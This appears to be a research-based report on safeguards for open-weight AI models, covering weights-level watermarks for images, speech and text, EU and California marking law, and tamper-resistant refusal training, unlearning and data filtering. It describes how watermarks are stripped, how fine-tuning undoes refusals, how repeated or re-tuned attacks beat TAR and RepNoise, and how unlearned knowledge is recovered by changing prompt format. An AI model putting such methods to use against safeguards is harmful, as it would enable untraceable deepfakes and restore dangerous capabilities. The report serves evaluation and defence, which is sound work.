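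The rule on identifiers suits open weights. Everyone downloads the same file, so a watermark built into it can identify the model but not the person using it.

### Where a developer can add the mark

A developer can add a mark at four points, and only one of them is inside the file that people download.

| Where the mark goes | How it gets there | What happens in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
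| Metadata | Software attaches a note to the finished file | The user's software may not write the note |
| The finished image or sound | A separate program alters it slightly | The user can leave the program out |
| The sampling process | Software steers the random choices the model makes as it generates | The user chooses the sampling software |
| The weights | Training changes the model so that its output contains the mark | The mark stays until somebody changes the model |

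Open weights also make metadata easier to forge. To prevent forgery, the software should sign the metadata with a secret key, but a key included in a public download is no longer secret. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) makes an exception to its key-protection rules for situations like this, such as when software runs locally.

The industry usually adds watermarks after generation, according to *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, a study from Meta (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026). These marks work with any model but provide little or no security when the model is open. The original release of Stable Diffusion had such a mark, and *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that a user could switch it off by disabling one line of code. The mark was also fragile when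 left on. In that paper's tests of the same technique, a detector read 86% of the hidden message correctly in untouched images, but only about half after cropping or brightening, which is no better than guessing.

An open releaser that wants the mark to travel with the model therefore has to put it in the weights.

### How Stable Signature works

Fernandez and colleagues, most of them at Meta, designed Stable Signature for latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. These models first produce a compressed version of a picture, and then a part called the decoder turns it into pixels. Stable Signature changes only the decoder:

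1. The researchers train two networks together. One hides a message of 48 bits (zeros and ones) in ordinary images, and the other, the extractor, reads it back. During training they crop, compress and otherwise edit the images, so the extractor learns to cope with editing. They keep only the extractor.
2. They choose a 48-bit signature for the model.
3. They fine-tune the decoder until the extractor finds the signature in the pictures it produces. They also penalise visible differences from the original decoder's pictures. This step takes fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor.
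4. They put the new decoder in place of the old one. From then on the model marks its pictures as it makes them, with no extra program to run.
5. To check a picture, they run the extractor on it and count how many of the 48 bits match the signature.

The decoder learned to hide the signal in textured areas, where people are unlikely to notice it, and not in plain backgrounds. The table shows how well the mark survived editing. For the last column, the researchers set the detector to wrongly flag only one unmarked image in a billion.

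| What happened to the picture | Bits read correctly | Marked pictures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% |
| Cropped to a tenth of its size | 95% | 84% |
| Cropped by half, brightened and compressed | 92% | 65% |

These are good results for a picture that has passed through a few phones and websites. They come from an image model that Meta trained internally, so results with another generator might be somewhat better or worse.

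### The arithmetic of a 48-bit mark

The extractor reads 48 bits from any picture, even one with no watermark. Each bit from an unmarked picture has an even chance of matching the signature, so 24 match on average, but very occasionally many more do. The detector therefore needs a threshold high enough that unmarked pictures almost never reach it.

Suppose the threshold is 41. There are 2^48 possible 48-bit messages, or about 281 trillion. To find how many of them match the signature in at least 41 places, one adds up the ways to get 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 bits wrong:

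1 + 48 + 1,128 + 17,296 + 194,580 + 1,712,304 + 12,271,512 + 73,629,072 = 87,825,941

Dividing by 2^48 gives a chance of about 3.1 in 10 million that an unmarked picture reaches the threshold. A platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag about 310 of them. With a threshold of 40, it would flag about 1,650.

Other detectors look for traces of AI generation instead of a watermark. The best one Fernandez and colleagues knew of in 2023 caught half of generated images and wrongly flagged about one real image in a hundred, which would be 10 million false alarms a day on the same platform.

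A threshold of 41 allows up to seven misread bits. A picture that someone has cropped, brightened and compressed has about four misread bits on average, so it usually passes. If the extractor could read only 80% of the bits, the average picture would match on about 38 bits and fail.

As more models use watermarks, a platform can tolerate fewer misread bits. If it compared each picture with the signatures of 1,000 models, it would have 1,000 chances of a false match. To keep the overall false-match rate below one in a million, it would have to raise the threshold to 44 matching bits, which allows only four misread bits.

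The formula holds only if the bits extracted from unmarked pictures behave like independent coin tosses. At first they didn't, so the researchers had to correct the extractor's output before they could use the formula.

### Marks in the weights after fine-tuning

Fernandez and colleagues also tried to train the mark out of the model, as a hostile user might. They found it hard to weaken the mark much without causing visible flaws in the pictures. This was encouraging for open releases, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues at Duke University later removed the mark from the model while keeping the quality of its pictures, as they reported in *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024).

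In January 2026 Rebuffi and colleagues published DistSeal, a successor to Stable Signature that can put a 64-bit mark in either the decoder or the generator, the part that composes the picture. The new mark survives editing better. After cropping, brightening and compression together, the extractor read 91% of the bits correctly from a DistSeal decoder, against 78% for Stable Signature's training method.

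Ordinary fine-tuning may be a bigger threat to such marks than deliberate removal, because so many people do it. To imitate a user adapting a model to their own pictures, Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned two generators on 50 unmarked images, without trying to damage the mark. One was a diffusion model and the other builds a picture piece by piece. Before fine-tuning, the extractor read at least 94% of the bits correctly in unedited pictures from both.

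| Generator | After gentle fine-tuning | After stronger fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 82% | 70% |
| Piece-by-piece model | 76% | 65% |

Guessing would match 50% of the bits, so these percentages are less impressive than they sound. By the same coin-toss arithmetic, a detector for a 64-bit mark needs at least 51 matching bits, or 80%, to keep false alarms below one in a million. The average picture would pass in only one of the four cases, and barely. Some pictures would score above average, so a platform could still catch part of the output, but it would miss many pictures from people who never meant to hide anything.

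A mark in the decoder survives this kind of fine-tuning because the user changes only the generator, but it disappears if the user replaces the decoder. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore recommend marking the generator when an unmarked decoder is already public, and the decoder when people will often update the generator. They accept that either mark can still be removed.

A company that offers an open model as a service may want to add its own watermark to each picture, but this second mark can also interfere with the built-in one. When Rebuffi and colleagues added a second watermark to pictures from the marked diffusion model, the accuracy of the built-in mark fell by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. For the piece-by-piece model, it fell by around one point or less.

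### AudioSeal, a mark for generated speech

The best-known watermark for generated speech, AudioSeal, also comes largely from Meta, but it is added to the finished recording. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) describe its training in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*.

One network takes a recording and produces a faint sound of the same length, which the software adds to the original. Training keeps this sound quiet and places it where louder sounds at a similar pitch will cover it. The researchers then replace random stretches of the marked recording with silence, unmarked speech or other recordings, and apply edits such as echo, noise and changes of speed. A second network, the detector, predicts whether the mark is present at each of 16,000 points in every second of audio. The two networks are trained together, so the first learns to make marks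 that are harder to hear but that the second can still detect.

Because the detector checks each instant separately, it can locate a few altered words in a long, genuine interview. When only one second of a ten-second clip was marked, the section it flagged matched that second almost exactly. The mark can also carry a 16-bit message identifying the model version. Listeners rated the quality of marked clips at 77 out of 100, close to the 80 they gave the originals.

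San Roman and colleagues tested detection on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips for each type of edit. Accuracy was between 98% and 100% for most edits, including MP3 compression and playing the clip a quarter faster. It was 91% with added white noise and 61% after one kind of filtering. The average was 96%, compared with 85% for an earlier system called WavMark. But the researchers chose the best threshold for each edit separately. A platform doesn't know how a clip was edited, so it has to use one threshold for all clips and should expect somewhat worse results.

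The AudioSeal watermark suits a company that hosts a voice generator, which is the use San Roman and colleagues recommend. If a developer publishes a voice model with AudioSeal attached, users can skip the watermarking step, as users of Stable Diffusion could.

### Keeping the detector private

Providing a tool for checking content is the easiest part of commitment 5 for a developer to keep after publishing the weights. The developer can run the detector on its own server for years, whatever people do with the model.

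The developer shouldn't publish the detector, though. San Roman and colleagues found that an attacker who had AudioSeal's detector could erase the watermark from most recordings and keep the sound quality high. Attackers without the detector had to damage the sound much more to remove the watermark. Fernandez and colleagues also advise keeping the Stable Signature extractor private, and add that someone who had it could put the watermark on real photographs. A politician could then pass off a genuine, embarrassing picture as AI-generated.

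If a company keeps its watermark detector private, outsiders have to take its word that the watermark works. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) argue that this is the real failure in how companies now watermark text. Anthropic and Google say their watermarks survive light editing and don't harm quality, but outsiders can't check this on the models the companies sell. Open weights make part of this checking easier. Researchers can generate any number of images from a published model, edit them, fine-tune the model, and submit the results to the developer's detection service. They could then measure how well the watermark survives these changes without special access, as long as the service answers enough queries.

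### Text from open-weight models

The White House pledge doesn't cover text, but the European law does. Every Claude model released after 2 August 2026 marks its text by slightly favouring certain words during sampling, and Google's Gemini has done something similar since 2024. This method only works if the developer controls the sampling software, so a developer who publishes the weights has to train the mark into them. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested the existing ways of doing this against common changes such as fine-tuning and merging, and concluded that none was durable. Newer methods do better. *MarkTune* (2025) reports detection close to that of sampling methods, with little loss of quality and strong resistance to changes in the model. The method in *OpenMarkX* (2025) detected 70% of marked text after 300 steps of fine-tuning,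 compared with 48% for the best earlier method, but its detection rate fell to 37% after 1,500 steps. Its detector also wrongly flagged 5% of unmarked text, far too many for a teacher checking essays. In *OpenStamp* (2026), every mark tested weakened under fine-tuning, though storing the weights at lower precision had little effect.

### What open releasers do in 2026

Time and expense are poor reasons to leave images unmarked, at least for models like Stable Diffusion. Stable Signature takes about a minute to install, and Meta has published the code for both it and DistSeal.

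The list of companies that have signed the European code is the clearest public sign of who intends to mark their output. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section on marking. Several of them publish weights for media generators, including Meta, the image companies Bria and Black Forest Labs (which makes the FLUX models), and the voice company Resemble AI. Microsoft, which released and then withdrew the VibeVoice speech model, has also signed.

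Alibaba and Tencent, which have published some of the most widely used open video generators, are not on the list. Stability AI is also missing, although it accepted the White House commitments in 2023. Companies can comply with the law in other ways, so a company's absence from the list doesn't show that its models lack marks.

Signing a watermarking pledge doesn't show that a company's published weights contain a watermark. The company may watermark the output of its own service and leave people who download the weights to add a watermark themselves. Buyers and regulators should ask each developer that publishes weights where it adds the watermark and how much of it remains after typical fine-tuning.

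### The European duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act turns a pledge much like commitment 5 into law, and extends it to text. Providers of AI systems must ensure that generated audio, images, video and text carry machine-readable marks and can be detected as artificial. The marks must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems "as far as this is technically feasible".

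The duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Ropes & Gray put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Under the code, images, audio and video should carry at least two layers of marking, normally signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive. For plain text, which can't hold metadata, a watermark is enough.

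*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) explains that Article 50 does not exempt free and open-source systems. But the Commission confirms that the obligation applies only to providers of *systems*, which are roughly products that people can use. Weights alone are a *model*, and the Commission invites model providers to sign the code voluntarily.

A developer that publishes only weights may therefore have no obligations under Article 50(2). If a small company builds a poster-making app on those weights, the company has to mark the posters. The code encourages the developer to build a mark into the model and allows the company to rely on it. The company would still be responsible if fine-tuning had weakened the mark, so it would have to test its own version.

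The law is least clear about the person most likely to cause harm, who strips a robust watermark from a deepfake and spreads it online. Slaughter and May expect difficult questions about who is liable in that case. The words "technically feasible" probably protect a developer that used a good watermark which a determined attacker removed, but they might not protect one that relied on an optional watermarking program when a watermark in the weights was available.

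### California's duty on licensors and download sites

California passed its AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942, in 2024. Assembly Bill 853 amended it in October 2025 and moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. The act requires makers of generative systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. The duties don't extend to text, as LexBlog notes. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*.

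Unlike the White House pledge, the act says what a developer must do when it lets others run its system. The text of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* sets out these steps:

- The developer must require by contract that anyone who licenses the system keeps its ability to add the disclosure.
- If the developer knows that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer do this, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out.
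- The licensee must then stop using the system.

This fits a company that licenses its generator to ten business customers, but it fits open weights badly. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT doesn't require users to keep a watermark, and it doesn't let the developer revoke the licence when someone removes one. A developer covered by the act would probably need a stricter licence, closer to Meta's for Llama, and would then have the usual trouble enforcing it. Because the 96 hours start only when the developer knows about the change, a developer that never looks at derivatives has less to do than one that scans for them.

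It may also be hard to tell whether the act covers a developer that only publishes weights. The threshold is a million monthly visitors or users, but such a developer has no service to visit and can't count the people who run its model.

From 1 January 2027, the amended act will extend to any website or app that offers Californians the source code or weights of a generative system, whether free or for a fee (Mayer Brown, 2025). These sites and apps must not knowingly make available a system that doesn't add the required disclosures.

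This rule could matter more than the duty on licensors, because a few repositories distribute most open models. A repository could ask for proof of a working mark before accepting a popular image generator. But Rebuffi and colleagues' results suggest that many derivatives of a marked generator will lose most of the mark by accident, and a repository with millions of models can't easily test them all. The word "knowingly" protects a site that hasn't checked. Unless regulators expect sites to check at least their most downloaded models, sites may mainly act on complaints.

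### Marking most content and missing the worst

Supporters of marking can accept the points above about removal and still argue that marks are useful. Most people who generate pictures have no reason to hide it and will never modify the decoder. If their pictures stay marked, platforms can label them automatically, search engines can filter them, and fewer people will be fooled by an image made as a joke and shared as news. Since a mark takes only a minute of computing to add, it can be worth adding even if it doesn't always work.

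Tse and colleagues make the opposing case, though some of them work for Z.AI, which releases open-weight models. They write that people can strip or get around any labelling built into open weights, and that malicious users can then mass-produce fake recordings and pictures with no detectable sign of their origin. They call this an "absence of enforceable AI content labeling".

Both sides can be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people post 1,000 pictures from an open model to a platform, and 50 of them are meant to deceive. The mark survives in 90% of the harmless pictures but only 10% of the deceptive ones. The platform detects the mark in 860 pictures, or 86%, which a company could truthfully advertise. It also misses 45 of the 50 pictures it most needed to catch.

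Watermarks also do little about harms that don't depend on deception. The modified image models that people use to make synthetic child sexual abuse material may no longer add a watermark, and the material is just as harmful with one. A fake nude of a classmate humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

Developers who release open weights should build in watermarks, which are easy to add and prevent some honest confusion, but they shouldn't count them as a safeguard when estimating the risk of deliberate fraud or abuse. People who use tools to check for marks need the same caution. If a newsroom finds a model's mark in a recording of a politician, it has strong evidence that a machine made the recording, provided the detector hasn't leaked. If it finds no mark, it has learned very little, and an audience used to labels may wrongly take the missing one as a sign that the recording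 is real.

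## Refusal training and safeguards meant to survive modification

Refusal training, like a watermark built into the weights, is included in every downloaded copy of the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* notes that open-weight models have few defenses and that developers rely most on refusal training.

Refusal training is also easy to undo. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning on only a few harmful examples suppressed a model's refusals. People do this routinely, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper and colleagues) mentions thousands of derivatives without safeguards.

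In its assessment of Inkling, Thinking Machines wrote that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight release. The company publishes weights itself, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. It cites research showing that refusal training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply, which helps explain why so little further training undoes it. Refusal training teaches the model to begin with a refusal but leaves its existing knowledge in place.

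Refusals can also weaken by accident. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data, sent it harmful requests, and scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much a reply would help with the request. The average score was 0.35, compared with 0.85 after deliberately harmful training. The researchers had searched for the settings that did the most damage, so an ordinary user would probably see a smaller effect. Still, a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own notes should retest the model's refusals afterwards.

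### What a tamper-resistant safeguard has to do

Since 2023, researchers have tried to build safeguards into the weights of language models that survive deliberate modification. To define the goal exactly, let θ be the published weights and A(B) the set of all modifications an attacker can make with a budget B of data and computing. H measures how much harm a model can help with, and U how well it does ordinary tasks. The developer wants weights for which

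H(a(θ)) ≤ h for every a in A(B), and U(θ) ≥ u

In words, no modification within the budget should raise the harmful capability above h, and the published model should still score at least u on ordinary tasks. This is stricter than the definition in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which requires safety after a broad range of strong attacks but not after all of them.

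Without the condition on ordinary work, a developer could meet the goal by overwriting the weights with random numbers. The limit on the attacker's budget is also necessary, because an attacker with unlimited money could train a new model without any safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of what the original training cost.

Most attackers also need the modified model to remain useful. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A developer can therefore also defeat an attack by making the modified model less useful. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences by their main approach. "Anchoring" defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while "self-destruction"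 defences let it learn but try to make the training ruin its other abilities.

The word "every" makes the definition hard to meet, because a developer can test a safeguard against dozens of attacks but not against all possible ones. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, suggest promising less, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so buyers know how much protection they are getting. However, stripping the safeguard from a model can have wider effects than opening one safe, because the person who does it can publish the modified model for everybody.

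### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in August 2024. It simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks fail. In its main use, the aim is to keep a model from being useful on a dangerous subject:

1. The researchers give the model an ordinary safeguard that lowers its score on the subject. This one doesn't have to resist tampering.
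2. They simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps on text about the subject. In each step, the software processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.
3. They measure how much the attack achieved.
4. They go back to the weights from before the attack and change them slightly, so that the same attack would have achieved less. They also penalise any change in how the model processes ordinary text.
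5. They repeat this 750 times with various attacks.

The quantity they minimise is a weighted sum:

λ₁ × (average success of the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (damage to ordinary abilities)

A larger λ₁ makes the model more resistant but less useful. Step 4 needs a shortcut, because working out how each original weight affected the result 64 steps later would take a great deal of computation. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift δ in the weights and changes θ to make θ + δ less useful to the attacker.

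The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured success. When they rewarded a high error for the attacker, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model would spread its guesses evenly over the possible next words.

They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work, but not the hazardous details, and random guessing gets about 25% of them right. RMU is an earlier method of making a model forget a subject. The post-attack scores are averages over 26 attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other fields, most of them 500 steps long.

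| Field | No safeguard | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | Other knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

These results were much better than those of any earlier method in the comparison, though the model's score on other subjects fell by about 11 points. TAR helped less with refusals. After five kinds of attack, a TAR model gave harmful answers in 63.9% of attempts to get them, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training, and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

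The averages also combine uneven results. TAR held up less reliably against some kinds of fine-tuning that were not used in its training, which matters because an attacker needs only one method that works.

### Why the first tests were too favourable

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues tested TAR again, along with RepNoise, a safeguard that pushes a model's internal response to harmful material towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

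Much of the difference came from repeating the attacks. RepNoise's developers had kept the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the settings, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one after the same attack. For TAR, they repeated three biosecurity attacks from the original paper, two of which had reportedly failed completely. In all three, the most successful run raised the score above 60%.

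Averaging an attack's results over several attempts makes a safeguard look stronger than it is, because an attacker can keep trying and use whichever copy turns out best. If a hypothetical attack works 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 83% in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵) and 97% in ten.

Small changes to the training settings also helped the attacks, as did switching from the original researchers' code to a widely used software library. TAR's resistance seems to have come partly from instability in the first few steps of further training, which spoiled some attacks. Attacks that got past those steps usually succeeded. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their measure of success partly to avoid a defence that worked only at the beginning.

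The side effects were larger than the original tests suggested. The second released version of the TAR model scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, down from 74.4% without TAR. It often answered harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects, with the rate on one test rising from 4.3% to 18.8%.

Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, and thanks five of them for useful discussions. Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may make tampering harder for some attackers or protect users who fine-tune a model without harmful intent. They want developers to specify which modifications a safeguard is meant to withstand and to test it thoroughly against them.

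### Why unlearning tends to hide knowledge

RMU and the first stage of TAR are forms of unlearning, further training meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of a subject. Unlearning usually works by scrambling the model's internal response to text on that subject but not to other text. If it worked fully, it would be a better safeguard than refusal training, because nobody could extract knowledge the model no longer had.

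In practice, the knowledge is easy to restore. The unlearning method RMU cut the model's biosecurity score from 70.5% to 31.2%, but the attacks raised it back to 64.9% on average. These results don't show whether the attacks uncovered old knowledge or taught the subject again, because many of them trained the model on text about biology.

Better evidence comes from the first released version of the TAR model. It scored about 25% when Qi and colleagues asked the questions in the benchmark's standard format, but over 45% when they asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. They did not train the model in between, so it must already have contained the biology knowledge behind the higher score. The format no longer affected the second version's score, but further training on text that the model was never supposed to forget largely restored it.

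This is probably because unlearning makes only a small change to a model that has already learned a great deal. Models acquire most of their knowledge from trillions of words in the first and longest phase of training, and Casper and colleagues write that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. A short round of unlearning rewards the model for failing to answer, and it is probably easier to block the model's access to the knowledge than to erase it. Filtering the training data avoids this problem because the model never learns the subject.

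Dangerous knowledge also overlaps with ordinary knowledge. TAR's developers had found biology texts among the material the first version was supposed to remember, and left them out for the second. That made the unlearning more thorough, but the second version did worse on harmless biology questions. A developer that removes a subject from a model therefore can't rely on a low score on one test. It has to check that the knowledge doesn't return when people ask differently or train the model further, and that the model still has related harmless knowledge.

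### What happens when the attacker keeps training

In 2026, Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a shared set of tests, because developers of defences had each been using different attacks and measures. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had special defences, and searched for the most damaging settings each time. Tampering overcame the safeguards of every model. Even the most resistant one reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under the worst attack while keeping at least 90% of its general ability.

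TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without it. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the test of general ability, against about 45% for the original. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used little training and only 2% harmful data. After the team tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it cut the harmfulness of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. These defences may therefore be worth using to protect people whose fine-tuning data happens to include something harmful, even if the defences won't stop someone trying to break the safeguard.

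Zloczower and colleagues tested how well six defences held up as an attacker trained for longer. They applied each defence to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, attacked every combination at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness throughout the training. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. At the highest learning rate, the six protected versions of Llama 3.1 ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected version ended at 0.528.

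One proposed reason these safeguards fail is that each prepares for a limited attacker. A defence might simulate only a few steps of training, or protect the model against only small changes to its weights. The developer has to set these limits before release, and the attacker can then train past them. Training the defence for longer raises the limits but doesn't remove them.

One combination did hold, with the VAA defence keeping the Zephyr model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the protected model was less capable from the start, scoring 0.43 on ordinary tasks compared with 0.66 for the unprotected Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and can't say whether VAA would survive a longer one. On Qwen3, VAA let harmfulness rise to 0.36 at the highest rate, but the model also lost almost half its ability on ordinary tasks, so the attacker would have gained less than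 the harmfulness score suggests.

### PATCHER and longer simulated attacks

TAR simulates short attacks because it needs new ones for every small adjustment to the model. PATCHER, a method from June 2026 by researchers mostly at Tsinghua University, makes longer simulations affordable by reusing them. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how it simulates an attack of 300 steps, records the total shift δ in the weights, and then trains the model for 1,000 steps against that same shift. It does this 15 times. In the training steps it minimises

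α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

where L is the model's error in giving safe replies to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to stay safe after the attack, and the second to be safe as published. The researchers set α to 0.5, because training could become unstable when they used only the first term. In their tests PATCHER took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training, or about one and a half times as long with more hardware.

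The main results are for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the share of one benchmark's harmful requests that the model answered with a fully harmful reply after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning.

| Harmful data in the attack | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same collection that PATCHER trained against | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| From a second collection | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
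| From a third collection | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER did very well when the attacker used familiar data, but barely better than ordinary training on the third collection. Its protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. TAR's poor figures deserve some caution because they come from the developers of a competing method. PATCHER's developers also tried it on models with 4 and 8 billion weights, but neither TamperBench nor the study by Zloczower and colleagues tested it, because both came out earlier.

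The mathematics behind PATCHER points to the same difficulty that Zloczower and colleagues describe. To improve the model, the defender needs to know which changes to the weights would help most after a real attack, and can only estimate this from a simulated one. For small learning rates η, the relative error of the estimate is at most about

η × (M × T + C × (T − S))

where T is the length of the real attack in steps, S is the length of the simulated one, and M and C are constants that depend on the model and data. A longer simulation shrinks the second part, which disappears when S equals T. But the attacker chooses T after release, and the first part grows with T however long the simulation was. This is only an upper limit, so the actual error could be much smaller. In the experiments, resistance improved quickly as the simulated attack went from 50 to 300 steps, and the gains then tailed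 off.

### Attack budgets and model sizes

Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome. According to their review, developers of safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have found that the best ones last only several hundred.

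Training a model for 500 steps is not much of a burden for an attacker. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that one 10,000-step test on a fairly small model cost about $200. At that rate, 500 steps would cost about $10. In its worst-case testing of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million. An attacker may not even need to train the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves have cheaper ways to get round its safeguards.

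Researchers have demonstrated nearly all of these defences on models with 8 billion weights or fewer, about a hundredth of the size of Muse Spark Open. Hossain and colleagues also attacked two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights and no special defence, and found them about as easy to modify as the small ones. This suggests that size alone doesn't protect a model, but not how a defence like TAR or PATCHER would perform at that scale. Each step of fine-tuning takes more computation on a larger model, which would help the defender if the attacker still needed as many steps. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of whether larger models take more or fewer steps to modify.

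## Filtering training data, and whether durable safeguards would meet the pledges

Refusal training and unlearning both leave most of a model's knowledge in place, which is why a little further training can bring it back. Data filtering removes a subject from the training data before training starts, so the model never learns it and an attacker has to teach it from scratch. This protection remains when the weights are copied, so a developer that publishes its weights can use filtering as fully as one that hosts its model.

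Filtering mistakes are expensive, however, because a developer may not discover that its filter missed something until the end of a long training run, and might then have to retrain the model.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the training data. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly general web text, with more instructive and specialised text at the end. The researchers wanted to remove knowledge close to biological weapons work, which they measured with WMDP's biology questions.

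Their filter worked in stages:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on sensitive biology and listed telltale terms, such as "pathogen".
2. Software searched all the training data for these terms. It kept every document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the general text.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and removed those it judged to be about the dangerous subjects.

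The filter used less than 1% as much computing as training did. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught, which was 8.4% of the general text and 9.4% of the specialised text. In a weaker version, they used the classifier on the specialised text only and removed 5.0% of it. They replaced the removed text with other material so that every model was trained on the same amount. Both versions removed many harmless documents because the researchers preferred losing those to keeping dangerous ones.

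Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. It was harder to measure how much biology knowledge they lacked, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a test in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

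They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal response to harmful text. Circuit breaking was one of the most tamper-resistant earlier methods.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Better than no safeguard | Slightly better than filtering |
| Questions without visible choices | About chance | Slightly worse than filtering |
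| Fine-tuning on harmless text | No change | Soon stopped working |
| Fine-tuning on sensitive biology | Resisted up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer also in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

The longest attacks used 305 million tokens of biology text, and filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the earlier safeguards did. Fine-tuning a filtered model on harmless text, such as a clinic's own notes, also won't accidentally undo the filtering, because the dangerous knowledge was never in the model.

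The main weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models did well, so a filtered model connected to a search engine might find and use what its developer left out. Adding circuit breaking fixed this weakness unless the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

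O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the answer needs the model less. This holds for a single fact, but a model could still save a novice a lot of work by reading a hundred papers and picking out the step that matters. Filtering might make a model worse at this, since human experts search their own field better than novices do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that nobody appears to have tested whether it does in large models.

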